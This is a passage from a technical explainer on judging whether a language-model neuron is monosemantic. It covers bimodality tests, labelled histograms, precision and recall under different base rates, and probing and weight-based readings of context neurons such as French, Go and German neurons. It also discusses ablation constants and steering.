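| 10% | 1.78 | 5.98 | 0.70 | 0.015 | about 1,400 |
| 50% | 0 | 1.38 | 0.72 | 0.093 | about 30 |

A huge sample of natural text can reveal a small second peak, but the dip test's result can depend on the sample size. Di Martino and colleagues show two similar distributions, each with a tiny second peak. The dip test classifies the one with 1,000 values as one-peaked and the one with 100,000 values as multimodal. They consider the small peak negligible and suggest averaging the results from many small random subsamples, for example of 100 values each. That would be a mistake for neurons, because the small peak may be the feature the analyst is looking for. A subsample of 100 tokens would contain,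 on average, only one token from a feature with a base rate of 1%.

In large samples, rounding alone can make the test reject a single peak. Language models often run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which neighbouring values between 1 and 2 are 1/128 apart. A standard bell curve rounded in this way has a dip of about 0.0009, which is above the critical value of about 0.0005 for a million tokens.

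### When one peak looks like two

Mixture fits detect small groups well because they respond to any departure from a single bell curve, so they can also favour two curves when the data has only one peak. For example, fitting two bell curves instead of one to 1,000 draws from an exponential distribution, which has one peak, typically improves the AIC by several hundred points, more than in the truly two-peaked example above. One narrow curve covers the crowded low values and a wide one covers the tail.

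This matters for neurons because activations after GELU are usually very skewed, so a mixture of two components would fit them better than one component for many neurons. Even with pre-activations, a feature that varies in strength can produce a long tail that two curves fit better than one. An analyst who prefers a mixture fit should therefore use the gap between the means, the two spreads and each component's share of the data to check whether the fitted curve itself has two peaks. The second peak should also be visible in the histogram, because it might come from the bell-curve assumption and not from the data.

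The bimodality coefficient can also be high for a skewed distribution with only one peak. The exponential distribution, with a skewness of 2 and a kurtosis of 9, has a coefficient of exactly 5/9. In *Quantifying Polarization*, Di Martino, Cinelli and colleagues (2025) tested the coefficient on 10,000 values from a steadily decreasing distribution and found that it indicated strong bimodality. Pfister and colleagues compare two samples of 100 values. One is skewed with a single peak, and the other is very similar but has a second peak. The one-peaked sample has the higher coefficient because the second peak makes the other sample less skewed.

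These differences can be very large on real data. *Comparison of scores for bimodality of gene expression distributions* applied seven scores to 22,283 genes. The dip test, using its critical value for 200 samples, rejected a single peak for eight genes. The bimodality index, a score based on a two-component fit, exceeded its recommended cutoff for 1,596. *A Unified Comparison of Stimulus-Driven, Endogenous Mandatory and 'Free Choice' Saccades* examined 180 sets of reaction times for eye movements. AIC favoured two components in 117 sets, while the bimodality coefficient passed its threshold in 45.

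Pfister and colleagues recommend using both the coefficient and the dip test, and checking the histogram when the two disagree. For neurons, I would give the coefficient less weight than the dip test, because the coefficient misses rare features and mistakes skewness for a second peak.

 The dip test is the better check on a mixture fit, provided that the sample contains enough tokens with the feature.

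### Balanced samples

The simplest way to get enough of those tokens is to choose text that contains many of them. For example, an analyst can collect equal amounts of French and English text and draw a histogram of the combined sample. If French makes up 1% of ordinary text, this multiplies the height of the French curve by 50 and roughly halves that of the English curve, which is why about 30 tokens are enough in the last row of the table.

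Even in a balanced sample, the dip test can miss two peaks that are close together. *Analyzing the fine structure of distributions* drew 15,500 values from each of two bell curves and gradually moved the curves apart. The test typically became significant at a gap of about 2.4σ, although two equal curves have two peaks at any gap above 2σ.

The second peak in a balanced sample shows only that the neuron's values differ between the two chosen kinds of text. Text the analyst left out, such as English passages with French names, might fill the gap between the peaks. The analyst can recover the natural proportions of the two chosen kinds by drawing a separate histogram for each and weighting it by that kind's share of ordinary text.

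Once the text has labels, there is also a more direct measure than counting peaks. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification* samples 100,000 Wikipedia tokens per language and calculates how much the histograms for each pair of languages overlap:

$$\text{overlap} = \int \min\big(p(v),\, q(v)\big)\, dv$$

Here *p* and *q* are the densities of the neuron's values in the two languages. The overlap is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they share no values. For two bell curves with the same standard deviation σ, the overlap is about 13% when their means are 3σ apart and 0.3% when they are 6σ apart, whatever the base rate. The method then splits the languages into the two groups that overlap least. The study describes this split as a way to select neurons, not as an assumption that they have two peaks.

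### What neuron studies do in practice

Most neuron studies judge the peaks by eye. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama show a histogram of a two-peaked unit in the language model RoBERTa, with neither peak at zero, and report no formal test. They find a unit's main peak by sorting its values into bins and taking the middle of the fullest bin. They study units in the attention component and avoid MLP neurons, partly because the MLP activation function is biased towards positive values, which makes the analysis harder.

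Neither the sparse-probing work nor the later study of universal neurons by Gurnee and colleagues depends on a test for two peaks.

A formal test would add little for a neuron whose French and English histograms barely overlap. Judging by eye is riskier when the feature is rare, because the result depends on how the analyst draws the plot. In the 1% example, the second peak would be one millimetre tall on a plot 10 centimetres high. A logarithmic vertical axis makes the peak and the dip before it easy to see.

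## Which inputs switch the neuron on?

A neuron with two well-separated peaks, one for French text and one for English, can still be read in several ways. It might respond to French, to any Romance language, to accented letters, or just to a few very common words such as "le" and "de". An analyst can choose between these readings only by examining the neuron's values on text for which the readings predict different values.

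The classic example of this work in language models is the 2023 sparse probing study by Gurnee and colleagues, who looked for neurons matching more than 100 features in seven Pythia models. The features came in ten groups, including the language of a passage, the programming language of a file, a word's grammatical role and the occupation of a person named in the text.

### Finding a candidate neuron

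A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a label from a model's activations, and a sparse probe uses only a few neurons. With only one neuron, the probe amounts to a cutoff on that neuron's value. For example, it labels a text as French if the value is above the cutoff (or below it, if the neuron has lower values on French). The researcher fits the cutoff on one set of texts and tests it on another.

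To find promising neurons, Gurnee and colleagues subtracted each neuron's average activation on text without the feature from its average on text with it. They kept the 1,024 neurons with the largest differences in each layer. Picking the neuron with the largest difference worked about as well as much slower methods, including one designed to find the provably best set of neurons.

The choice of "other text" matters a great deal, as Gurnee and colleagues illustrate with a probe for politicians. If the researcher compares politicians' names only with other people's names, a neuron for anything political would separate the two groups just as well as a neuron for politicians. If the researcher uses random tokens instead, few of which concern people, a neuron for people in general would also separate them well.

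The researchers point out that their own datasets had weaknesses of this kind. All the natural-language samples came from the proceedings of the European Parliament, so a neuron for formal political French could be mistaken for a French neuron. The code samples were whole source files, many of which contain licences and comments in plain English. The researchers ignored the first 50 tokens of each sequence to remove some of this English text.

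A probe can also have several equally good neurons to choose from. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) re-examined a claim that a few neurons detect hallucination, a model's tendency to state falsehoods. Across three tests on Google's Gemma 3 4B, 19 of the 22 selected neurons correlated strongly with other inputs to the probe (above 0.7 in absolute value). The selection was only moderately stable under resampling of the data. This undermines the claim that the selected neurons are special, but a neuron with near-duplicates can still be monosemantic.

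Some features have no good candidate neuron. When Gurnee and colleagues probed for false statements, small sets of neurons did poorly, and accuracy kept rising until it reached 90% with about 1,024 neurons. Even then, they suspected that the probe was detecting the model's response to an unexpected ending rather than a feature for falsehood.

### The labelled histogram

The next step is to record the candidate's pre-activation on every token and draw separate histograms for text with and without the feature. If a neuron that seems to detect French responds only to French nouns, the histograms would show many French tokens at the "off" level. An average over whole passages would not show this.

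Gurnee and colleagues show these histograms for a French neuron, a neuron for the programming language Go and a neuron for US Patent Office documents. Each neuron was active almost only on its own kind of text. The researchers compared French with eight other European languages, Go with eight other programming or markup languages, and patent documents with text from eight other sources, such as court opinions, emails and scientific abstracts. Court opinions are an especially useful comparison because, like patents, they are formal and full of legal language. The researchers give 21 more examples from three of the models.

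Wang, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Towards Emergence*, used sparse probing on the same family of models to find a neuron in Pythia 2.8B that separates Python from eight other languages. They also show a neuron in Pythia 70M whose values are lower on English than on the eight other European languages. Its average value is well above zero, so it is usually active and English lowers its activation.

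A sample made up entirely of European languages can't show whether the neuron responds to English or to languages other than English. Source code or tables of numbers would help, since they are not prose in any language. If the neuron has its usual high value on them, English is the exception that lowers it. If it is low on them too, the neuron is better described as responding to foreign-language text.

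### The same token in different texts

French and English histograms can separate because the two languages use different words. A neuron that responds to the 50 most common French words, wherever they appear, would have high values on a large share of French tokens and on very few English ones. To rule this out, an analyst can hold the token fixed and change the text around it. If the neuron responds to French, its value on "table" should be high in a French sentence and low in an English one.

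Gurnee and colleagues calculated a neuron's average activation on each token separately for each kind of text, then sorted the tokens by the size of the difference. The Go neuron, in the seventh layer of Pythia 1B, activated on the keyword "return" only in Go code, although many programming languages have that keyword. The neuron therefore can't simply be detecting the word. The researchers suggest that one role of such neurons is to help the model distinguish between uses of a token that occurs in many contexts.

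A neuron's average activation on each token can also correct a reading. Probes for athletes in particular sports found neurons that were active on the athletes' names. The averages showed that most of these neurons responded to words about the sport in general. The ice hockey neuron seemed to be a neuron for Canada.

The context neurons had exceptions too. Many of the code neurons were inactive in code comments. The French neuron was active on French names and other tokens strongly associated with France, even when the surrounding text was in another language.

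The comments are easy to explain, because a comment in a Python file is usually English prose, and the file's label is arguably wrong for those tokens. The French names are harder to explain. The neuron might represent anything to do with France, in which case English words such as "Paris" and "France" should activate it however much English surrounds them. Or it might represent French text, and activate on a French name because the name is strong evidence that French is coming. In that case, its value should fall again when the sentence continues in English, and a long English context should weaken its response to the name.

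### Precision and recall

Exceptions are easier to judge when we know how common they are. Choose a cutoff and count four kinds of token: true positives (TP), which have the feature and are above the cutoff; false positives (FP), which are above it without the feature; false negatives (FN), which have the feature but are below it; and true negatives, which have neither property. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

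Precision is the share of tokens above the cutoff that have the feature. Recall is the share of tokens with the feature that are above the cutoff. F1 combines them and is low if either is low.

For the invented neuron with 1,000 French and 1,000 English tokens, 850 French tokens and 10 English tokens have activations above a cutoff of 1.5. Precision for French is 850/860, or about 99%, recall is 85%, and F1 is about 91%.

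Gurnee and colleagues used F1 to rank neurons. The best single neuron scored about 0.83 when averaged over all their models and features, using the best layer for each, while a randomly chosen neuron scored 0.57. An F1 of 0.6 is therefore very weak evidence that a neuron is specifically related to a feature.

Which errors a neuron makes can suggest a better description of it.

| Precision | Recall | What it suggests |
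|---|---|---|
| High | High | The description fits this sample |
| Low | High | The neuron responds to something broader, or to several unrelated things |
| High | Low | The neuron responds to something narrower |
| Low | Low | The description is mostly wrong, or overlaps only partly with the right one |

Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron in Pythia 6.9B with high recall and low precision for passive verbs. It activated on every passive verb, but also on neighbouring prepositions and on past participles in phrases that modify a noun. Using a probe for verbs, they found a neuron with the opposite pattern, which activated on most verbs, especially infinitives, but not on passives or several other forms. Neither neuron matches a standard grammatical category, and the researchers warn against assuming that a model's features will follow familiar human categories.

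An analyst can't tell a broad neuron from a polysemantic one by its low precision alone, and has to read the false positives. For a supposed French neuron, false positives in Italian and Catalan would suggest a broader feature, while chess notation would suggest a second, unrelated one.

Low recall may mean that several neurons each represent part of a feature. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a small model might have one neuron for words in capitals, while a larger one might have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and people shouting online. Each could have near-perfect precision for capitals but low recall.

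A neuron can also look too broad because the cutoff is too low. Gurnee and colleagues trained their probes as though examples with and without the feature were equally common, although only about 11% of the passages in the language datasets were in any given language. This tends to set a lower cutoff than training on the true proportions would, which raises recall and lowers precision. Before concluding that a neuron is too broad, an analyst should check whether a higher cutoff removes the false positives.

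### When the feature is rare

Precision depends heavily on how common the feature is in the sample. If *R* is recall, *f* is the false-positive rate (the share of tokens without the feature that are above the cutoff) and *p* is the base rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{Rp}{Rp + f(1-p)}$$

Suppose a neuron has 97% recall and a 3% false-positive rate. In a balanced sample of 20,000 tokens, it is above the cutoff on 9,700 tokens with the feature and 300 without it, so its precision is 97%. If only 1% of the 20,000 tokens have the feature, it is above the cutoff on 194 tokens with the feature and 594 without it, so its precision is about 25%.

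| Share of tokens with the feature | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | 97% |
| 11% (one language in nine) | 80% | 88% |
| 1% | 25% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 6% |

The neuron and the cutoff are the same in every row. In the balanced sample, the neuron would seem to be an excellent detector. In ordinary text, three out of four tokens that turn it on would have nothing to do with the feature. Keeping precision at 97% with a base rate of 1% would require a false-positive rate of about 0.03%.

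This may not mean that the neuron is polysemantic. If its values follow two equally wide bell curves, 97% recall and a 3% false-positive rate imply that the means are about 3.8 standard deviations (σ) apart, with the cutoff halfway between them. Moving the cutoff up to 3σ above the lower mean reduces recall to 78% but raises precision from 25% to 85%. Most of the false positives came from the upper tail of the "off" curve.

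A higher cutoff would not help if the false positives came from a second feature that activates the neuron as strongly as the first, because it would remove tokens with either feature at about the same rate. So the analyst should report how strongly the false positives activate the neuron as well as how many there are. A few with activations near the upper peak are more worrying than many just above the cutoff.

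### Trying to break the reading

Random samples contain few texts on which two similar readings disagree, so writing or collecting such texts on purpose is more efficient. The table gives some tests for a proposed French neuron, with the value the French reading predicts for each.

| Test text | Other reading that it tests | Prediction if the neuron responds to French |
|---|---|---|
| French chat messages and recipes | Formal or political French | High |
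| French with the accents removed | Accented letters | High |
| Italian, Catalan and Romanian | Romance languages | Low |
| English news about Paris | Anything to do with France | Low |
| A shuffled list of French words | French vocabulary without French grammar | Unclear |
| English with one French quotation | Topic of the whole passage | High only around the quotation |

The analyst should write down the predictions before running the model. Gurnee and colleagues' French neuron would probably fail on at least some tokens in the test with news about Paris. The analyst would then need new texts to test a revised description, such as "French text or words closely associated with France".

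Small edits to a text can show which parts of it activate the neuron. The analyst can remove one word at a time, replace it with a synonym, or cut off the beginning of the passage, and see when the neuron's value drops. These edits should follow the model's token boundaries, because a name may consist of four tokens, and a neuron that seems to detect the whole name may still activate when one of them is wrong.

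None of this can prove that a neuron has only one feature. As Gurnee and colleagues point out, a proof would require a precise account of what counts as French and a search through billions of tokens to check that the neuron's activations match it. Very rare features are the hardest to rule out. If an unrelated feature appears on one token in ten million, a random sample of a million tokens has only about a 10% chance of containing it.

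Gurnee and colleagues recommend looking at the texts that activate the neuron most in collections expected to contain little French. For example, an analyst could look at the highest activations in source code, medical abstracts and court opinions separately. In the full dataset, thousands of French passages would rank above these examples.

### What the input weights add

A neuron's input weights determine its response to every possible residual stream, including those that no test text has produced. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) describes the simple case, in which a neuron has no gate and detects one direction. If we know the directions that represent features, we can compare them with the neuron's input weights to see which features should raise its value.

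We rarely know many of those directions for language models. Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, is an easier case. Linear probes can read the state of the board from its 512-dimensional residual stream, with one set of directions for whether each square is empty and another for whether a piece belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent.

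The input weights of neuron L5N1393 (neuron 1393 in layer 5) line up mainly with three conditions: square C0 is empty, D1 holds an opponent's piece and E2 holds one of the player's own. The squares lie on a diagonal, so this pattern makes C0 a legal move. The probe directions account for 64% of the neuron's input vector, leaving about a third unexplained. If this figure refers to squared length, it is far above the 24% or so expected for a random vector, since the probes cover roughly 124 of the 512 dimensions.

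The labelled histogram partly supports this reading. Nearly all of the neuron's high values come from boards with the three-square pattern, but many boards with the pattern have negative values. At a high cutoff, the neuron therefore detects the pattern with high precision but low recall. It may well have a single feature that includes some further condition, perhaps one in the unexplained part of its input vector.

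Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, found a way to read context neurons in a real language model largely from its weights. The method applies to the first layer of GPT-2 small, where attention works directly on the tokens and their positions. Six of that layer's attention heads (units that gather information from earlier tokens) spread their attention broadly, and how they spread it depends only weakly on what the tokens are.

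An attention head divides its weights by a total so that they add up to 1. For these six heads, the total varies fairly little between texts, so Gibson measured it on one "calibration text" and treated it as a constant. The heads' combined contribution to a neuron's pre-activation is then roughly a weighted sum over the preceding tokens:

$$z_{\text{context}} \approx \sum_{i} \text{pos}_i \, c(x_i)$$

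Here pos*ᵢ* is a weight that depends on the position of token *xᵢ*, and *c*(*xᵢ*) is that token's contribution to the neuron. We can calculate *c* for every token in the vocabulary and list the tokens that raise or lower the neuron's value most.

For neuron 704, the tokens with the highest contributions include "favour", "colour", "London" and "BBC". Those with the lowest include "favor", "color", "Texas" and "baseball". Gibson says it distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. The neuron was not active on the calibration text, so the method can find neurons for kinds of text absent from the calibration set. Other neurons responded to astronomy, religion and source code.

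The lists mix spelling with topics, so an article about London in American spelling should give neuron 704 an intermediate value. If a test confirms this, "Commonwealth English" is slightly too narrow a description.

Across 1,000 texts, the median correlation between the approximation and the heads' true contribution was about 0.95. The approximation was less accurate for the Bible, which has an unusual share of very common words such as "the" and "of". The approximation also covers only part of the neuron's input, because it leaves out the other attention heads and keeps the current token fixed as "the". Gibson did not extend the method to later layers or to models such as Pythia and Llama, which use rotary position encoding, a different way of representing token positions.

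*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* tries to interpret gated neurons in newer models. Its method starts from a neuron's gate weights and searches for nearby directions that align strongly with a small set of tokens. A language model then describes each direction, using those tokens and some text examples. To test a description, the researchers generated 40 sentences that match it and 40 that don't, and checked whether the neuron's average peak value was significantly higher on the matching sentences.

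Between 46% and 71% of descriptions passed, depending on the layer and the model (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct or Gemma-2-2B-it), compared with 17% to 25% for a random baseline. The test is fairly easy because, with 40 sentences in each group, a difference of about 0.37 standard deviations is enough to pass, and two bell curves that close together overlap by 85%. Passing shows that a description captures something that raises the neuron's value, but not that the two groups form separate peaks with few exceptions.

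### Context neurons in newer models

The French, Go and patent neurons come from models that are small and old by current standards. Wang and colleagues give some reason to expect fewer such neurons in larger models. They took 1,000 random neurons from each of six Pythia models and, for each neuron, found the kind of text that moved its value furthest from the average. They then compared the cumulative distribution of distances from the average on that text with the distribution on the whole sample, and measured the largest gap between the two. For typical neurons, this gap shrank as the models grew from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. But the largest model has over 40 times as many neurons as the smallest, so it could have more context neurons in total even if they make up a smaller share.

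Studies of newer models do find many candidates. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) describes a common method. For each neuron, the method computes the share of tokens in each language on which the neuron is positive, then rescales these shares to add up to 1. It selects neurons whose rescaled shares have low entropy, meaning they are concentrated in one or two languages.

The rescaled rate for a language is the precision the neuron would have for that language in a sample with equal numbers of tokens from each language. Suppose a neuron is positive on 80% of French tokens and 2% of tokens in each of six other languages. Its rescaled rate for French is 0.80/0.92, or 87%. A neuron that is positive on 8% of French tokens and 0.2% of tokens in each other language has the same rescaled rates, although its recall for French is only 8%. The method therefore also requires a neuron to be positive on a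 high percentage of tokens in at least one language.

With this method, *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) identified neurons in Llama 3.1 for most of the programming languages it tested, but not for Java or C#, which the model represents much like other languages. *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (2025) scored neurons by how strongly they activate and by the estimated influence of that activation on the model's errors. It found some neurons specialised for a single programming language and others that matter for code in general.

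*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* compares the whole histogram for each language. In Llama-3.1-8B, it selected the 1% of neurons with the least overlap between groups of languages, and 2,972 of these set a single language apart. That count doesn't show that the histograms are cleanly separated, because a rule that always selects the top 1% will find thousands of neurons either way.

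The study's results for Chinese show how much a neuron's description can depend on which languages are compared. About 93% of the neurons associated with Chinese grouped it with at least one other language, and 58% grouped it with Japanese alone. The researchers attribute the grouping with Japanese to the characters that the two writing systems share. In a sample of only Chinese and English, these neurons would look specific to Chinese. Adding Japanese would correct that description. Comparing Japanese tokens written in the shared characters with those written in the phonetic kana scripts would then show whether the neurons respond to the characters themselves.

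Gated neurons also need to be checked at the negative end of their range. Arora and colleagues describe a neuron in one of the last layers of Llama 3.1 8B that has its strongest positive values on the English pronoun "it" and its strongest negative values on various Russian nouns and pronouns. A researcher who looked only at the positive end might call it a neuron for "it" and miss the Russian words.

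## Does the model use the neuron as that feature?

A neuron can separate French from English almost perfectly and still have no influence on what the model predicts. Its input weights and bias determine when it activates, but its effect on the rest of the model depends on its output weights. If these are close to zero, or point in a direction that no later layer responds to, the neuron's two peaks make no difference to the output. Tests on inputs can't detect this, which is one reason Gurnee and colleagues warn that probing offers limited insight into causation.

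The neuron may also do less than its label suggests. For example, a "French neuron" that is active on all French text might only raise the probability of accented letters. To find out what a neuron does, researchers change its value while the model is running and measure how the predictions change.

### Ablation and steering

An ablation fixes the neuron at one constant value on every token, so it no longer carries information about the text. Researchers usually measure the damage by how much the loss rises. The loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the loss is 2.0 and an ablation raises it by 10%, the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token falls from 13.5% to 11.1%.

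If the model uses the neuron as a French feature, the loss should rise on French text and hardly change on other text. A rise on all text would suggest that the neuron has a more general role, or that the chosen constant disturbs the model.

In steering, the researcher sets the neuron to its "on" level on text without the feature and checks whether the output changes to match. For example, turning on a French neuron in the middle of an English passage should make French words more likely. Steering tests whether the neuron's value is enough to change the output, whereas ablation tests whether the output depends on the neuron when everything else is intact. A neuron with several duplicates could easily fail the ablation test and pass the steering test.

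The "on" peak is a sensible value for steering because extreme values can have quite different effects. *Do we need sparsity afterall?*, an exploratory forum post about Google's Gemma-2-2B, describes a neuron that slightly favours "Austin" over "the" as the next word after a prompt about the capital of Texas. Adding between 0.25 and 2 to the neuron's value strengthened this preference a little, but large changes in either direction sharply weakened it.

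### Which constant to use

Researchers often fix a neuron at its mean activation, which works badly for a neuron with two peaks. The example neuron from the first section activates at about −0.10 on English and 1.95 on French, so its mean is about 0.93 in a sample with equal amounts of each. It rarely takes values near that mean. Only 150 of the 2,000 tokens in the invented sample had activations between 0.5 and 1.5.

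Fixing the neuron at 0.93 removes about half of the French signal from French text and adds half of a French signal to English text. The loss could rise on both, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that the neuron has little to do with French in particular. The size of the effect would also be hard to interpret, because later neurons apply their own nonlinear functions and half of the signal might have nearly all of the usual effect or almost none.

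Fixing the neuron at its "feature absent" peak avoids both problems. English text is then almost undisturbed, and French text loses the whole signal.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, give a useful way to compare constants. They studied pairs of statements, one true and one false, but their scale works for any two kinds of text. Let *a* be the neuron's value on the text in question, *a*′ its value on the opposite kind, and *m* the midpoint between them. Fixing the neuron at *v* then corresponds to a "dose" of

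$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}$$

The dose is 1 if the neuron keeps its normal value, −1 if it takes the value it would have on the opposite kind of text, and 0 if it is halfway between those values. The table gives the dose on French text for the example neuron and for an invented unit whose two peaks are both far from zero.

| Constant | Peaks at −0.10 and 1.95 | Peaks at 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
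| Zero | −0.90 | −2 |
| Mean of a sample that is half French | 0 | 0 |
| Mean of a sample that is 1% French | −0.98 | −0.98 |
| Mean of English text only | −1 | −1 |
| Main peak of a sample that is 1% French | −1 | −1 |
| Main peak of a sample that is mostly French | 1 | 1 |

Zero is nearly the right replacement value for the first neuron, whose "off" level is just below zero. It is a poor choice for the second unit because it lowers the unit's value on French text by 3, when lowering it by 2 would remove the whole signal. It would also be a poor choice for the neuron in Pythia 70M that is usually active and whose value drops on English text. The mean is a good choice if the feature is rare in the sample but a bad one if the sample is balanced, as samples for studying two-peaked neurons usually are.

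Ahmad and colleagues treat the midpoint as neutral because it favours neither kind of text. This makes sense for true and false statements, where neither is the default. But a French neuron has a default, which is its level on non-French text, the great majority of all text.

Pochinkov and colleagues proposed peak ablation, which fixes each unit at its most common value. They expected any constant to do damage both by removing information and by giving later layers unusual inputs, and they thought the most common value would limit the second effect. In their tests, Mistral 7B normally predicted 60.1% of tokens correctly. With a randomly chosen half of its attention units fixed, it predicted 51.3% correctly with peak ablation, 49.7% with mean ablation and 48.0% with zero ablation. Replacing the units' values with values from random inputs reduced accuracy much further, to between 18% and 27%.

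The order was different in RoBERTa with 90% of the units fixed, where zero ablation left 11.2% accuracy and peak ablation left only 6.4%. Most of these units have a single peak near zero, so the three constants are usually close together and the comparison is weak evidence about two-peaked neurons. Peak ablation can also fail to remove the feature, as the last row of the table shows. If most of the sample is French, the main peak is the "on" level, and fixing the neuron there barely changes its value on French text. It is safer to draw the labelled histogram first and take the "off" level from that.

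### Context neurons in small and large models

Gurnee and colleagues fixed individual context neurons at zero on every token and measured the loss on each kind of text. The loss rose clearly on each neuron's own kind of text and hardly changed on the others. This is good evidence that the models used the neurons for the contexts in their labels. It also suggests that zero was close to the neurons' "off" level, since a constant far from that level would have raised the loss on other text too.

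Fixing one neuron raised the average loss on French passages by 8% in the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, but by only 0.2% in the 6.9-billion-parameter model.

The simplest explanation is that one neuron is a smaller share of a larger model. The larger model has over 40 times as many neurons, and the effect of ablating the French neuron is 40 times smaller, so the neuron could be equally important relative to an average neuron in both models. This comparison is rough because it covers only two models and the effects of separate ablations don't simply add up.

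A larger model might also have several French neurons, so that the others still signal French when one is held fixed. It might divide the feature into narrower ones, such as legal French and conversational French. Or its later layers might identify the language again from the surrounding words, and so depend less on one earlier neuron.

Researchers could separate some of these explanations by fixing the activations of several neurons at once. If fixing the 40 best French neurons in the larger model raised the loss by around 8%, the larger model would seem to rely on French neurons about as much as the smaller one, but to spread that reliance over more of them. Fixing randomly chosen neurons would provide a baseline, because 0.2% may still be far more than a typical neuron contributes. The two percentages alone don't show that French neurons in larger models are less monosemantic.

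### The German neuron

In *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023) traced the effects of one context neuron in much more detail. They used the 70-million-parameter Pythia model and text from the European Parliament. For each neuron, they collected 10,000 activations on German text and 10,000 on English, fitted a cutoff on 16,000 of these values and tested it on the other 4,000. The best neuron, L3N669 (neuron 669 in layer 3), reached an F1 of 0.97.

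They then fixed the neuron at its average activation on English text, and the loss on German text rose by more than 10%. They called this mean ablation, but the English average is the neuron's "feature absent" level, not its overall mean, which lies between the two peaks.

Pythia's developers released checkpoints, copies of the model saved throughout training, which let Quirke and colleagues see when this dependence arose. The neuron had reached an F1 of 0.9 by checkpoint 13. At checkpoint 20, fixing its activation raised the loss on German by only 0.4%, and the increase didn't pass 10% until around checkpoint 100. For a long stretch of training, the neuron therefore detected German very well, but the model barely depended on it. A labelled histogram from checkpoint 20 would not have shown how little the model used the neuron.

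#### Direct and indirect effects

A neuron can affect the output in two ways. Its direct effect comes from what it adds to the residual stream, which the model converts at the end into a score (a logit) for each token. Its indirect effect comes from later layers, which respond to what the neuron added with additions of their own.

To measure the direct effect, Quirke and colleagues ran the model normally and saved the outputs of all later layers. They then ran it again with the neuron fixed, replacing the later layers' new outputs with the saved ones. The later layers couldn't react to the ablation, so any remaining change was direct. To measure the indirect effect, they saved the later layers' outputs from a run with the neuron fixed and used them in a run where the neuron behaved normally.

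We can also estimate the direct effect from the weights. Each token *t* has a vector **u**ₜ in the matrix that turns the residual stream into logits. Leaving out the final rescaling, the neuron changes the logit of *t* by

$$\Delta \ell_t = a\,(\mathbf{w}_{\text{out}} \cdot \mathbf{u}_t)$$

The example neuron has output weights (0.2, 0, −0.4). If the French word "le" has the vector (1, 0, −2), its dot product with these weights is 1. The neuron then raises the logit of "le" by 1.95 on French text and lowers it by 0.10 on English text. That difference multiplies the odds of "le" by nearly 8 relative to any token whose logit doesn't depend on the neuron.

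Quirke and colleagues made this calculation for 188 common German and 188 common English tokens. The German neuron strongly raised the logits of the German tokens and had almost no effect on those of the English ones. This result matches the neuron's label well, and it is a different kind of evidence from the histogram because it depends only on the neuron's output weights.

#### Completing German phrases

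The indirect effect was also large. Some neurons in later layers respond to the beginning of a common German sequence and raise the probability of the token that completes it, but only if the German neuron is active. Quirke and colleagues call these sequences contextual n-grams (an n-gram is a run of *n* tokens).

A single GELU neuron can combine two conditions in this way. Let *g* be 1 if the German neuron is on and *n* be 1 if the sequence has begun, and give the later neuron the pre-activation

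$$z = -3 + 2g + 2n$$

If both conditions hold, *z* is 1 and the activation is about 0.84. If only one holds, *z* is −1 and the activation is about −0.16. The German neuron's two clear levels are useful here because they put the later neuron well above or well below its threshold.

The researchers tested this on 189 German sequences of three tokens, each placed after 20 random common German tokens. In the fully trained model, fixing the German neuron's activation more than doubled the loss on these sequences. They had chosen sequences for which the neuron mattered, so the figure doesn't apply to German phrases in general.

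The model had learned to complete the sequences by about checkpoint 10, long before it came to depend on the German neuron to do so. Its predictions didn't noticeably improve as this dependence grew, and the researchers don't know why the dependence developed. They suggest it may keep the later neurons from activating by mistake on similar sequences in other languages.

The experiments show that the model uses L3N669 as a German signal in at least two ways. Quirke and colleagues say they are unsure whether the neuron contributes to any circuit besides the one that completes these phrases. All the German text came from parliamentary proceedings, so the 10% figure might be different for recipes or chat messages.

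### Good detectors with no visible effect

Quirke and colleagues found 229 neurons, about 2% of the model's total, that detected German with an F1 of at least 0.85 at some checkpoint. They fixed each one's activation separately at checkpoints throughout training. Unlike L3N669, most had no noticeable effect on the loss for either German or English.

This result should make us cautious about reading a neuron as a feature when the only evidence is a good labelled histogram. But some of the 229 neurons had weaker histograms than L3N669. For two equally wide bell curves and a balanced sample, an F1 of 0.85 corresponds to a gap of about 2.1σ between the means, barely enough for a second peak, compared with about 3.8σ for an F1 of 0.97. Many of the neurons also detected German only briefly, and their scores dropped steeply between checkpoints 10 and 15.

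The model might also have used some of these neurons without depending on any one of them. Suppose two identical neurons each raise the logit of the correct German word by 4 relative to the only plausible English alternative. Without these neurons, the two words would be equally likely.

| Neurons fixed at "off" | Lead of the German word | Its probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 8 | 99.97% | 0.0003 |
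| One | 4 | 98.2% | 0.018 |
| Both | 0 | 50% | 0.69 |

Fixing both neurons does almost 40 times as much damage as fixing one. A researcher who tested each neuron alone would find two small effects and might dismiss both, even though the model's preference for the German word depends entirely on the pair.

Both neurons can be monosemantic for German, so a small ablation effect is not evidence against monosemanticity. It does weaken the claim that the model depends on this particular neuron. To find out whether the model uses the neuron at all, researchers can hold its activation and those of its likely duplicates fixed, use its output weights to measure its direct effect, or try steering with it.

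### The sentiment neuron

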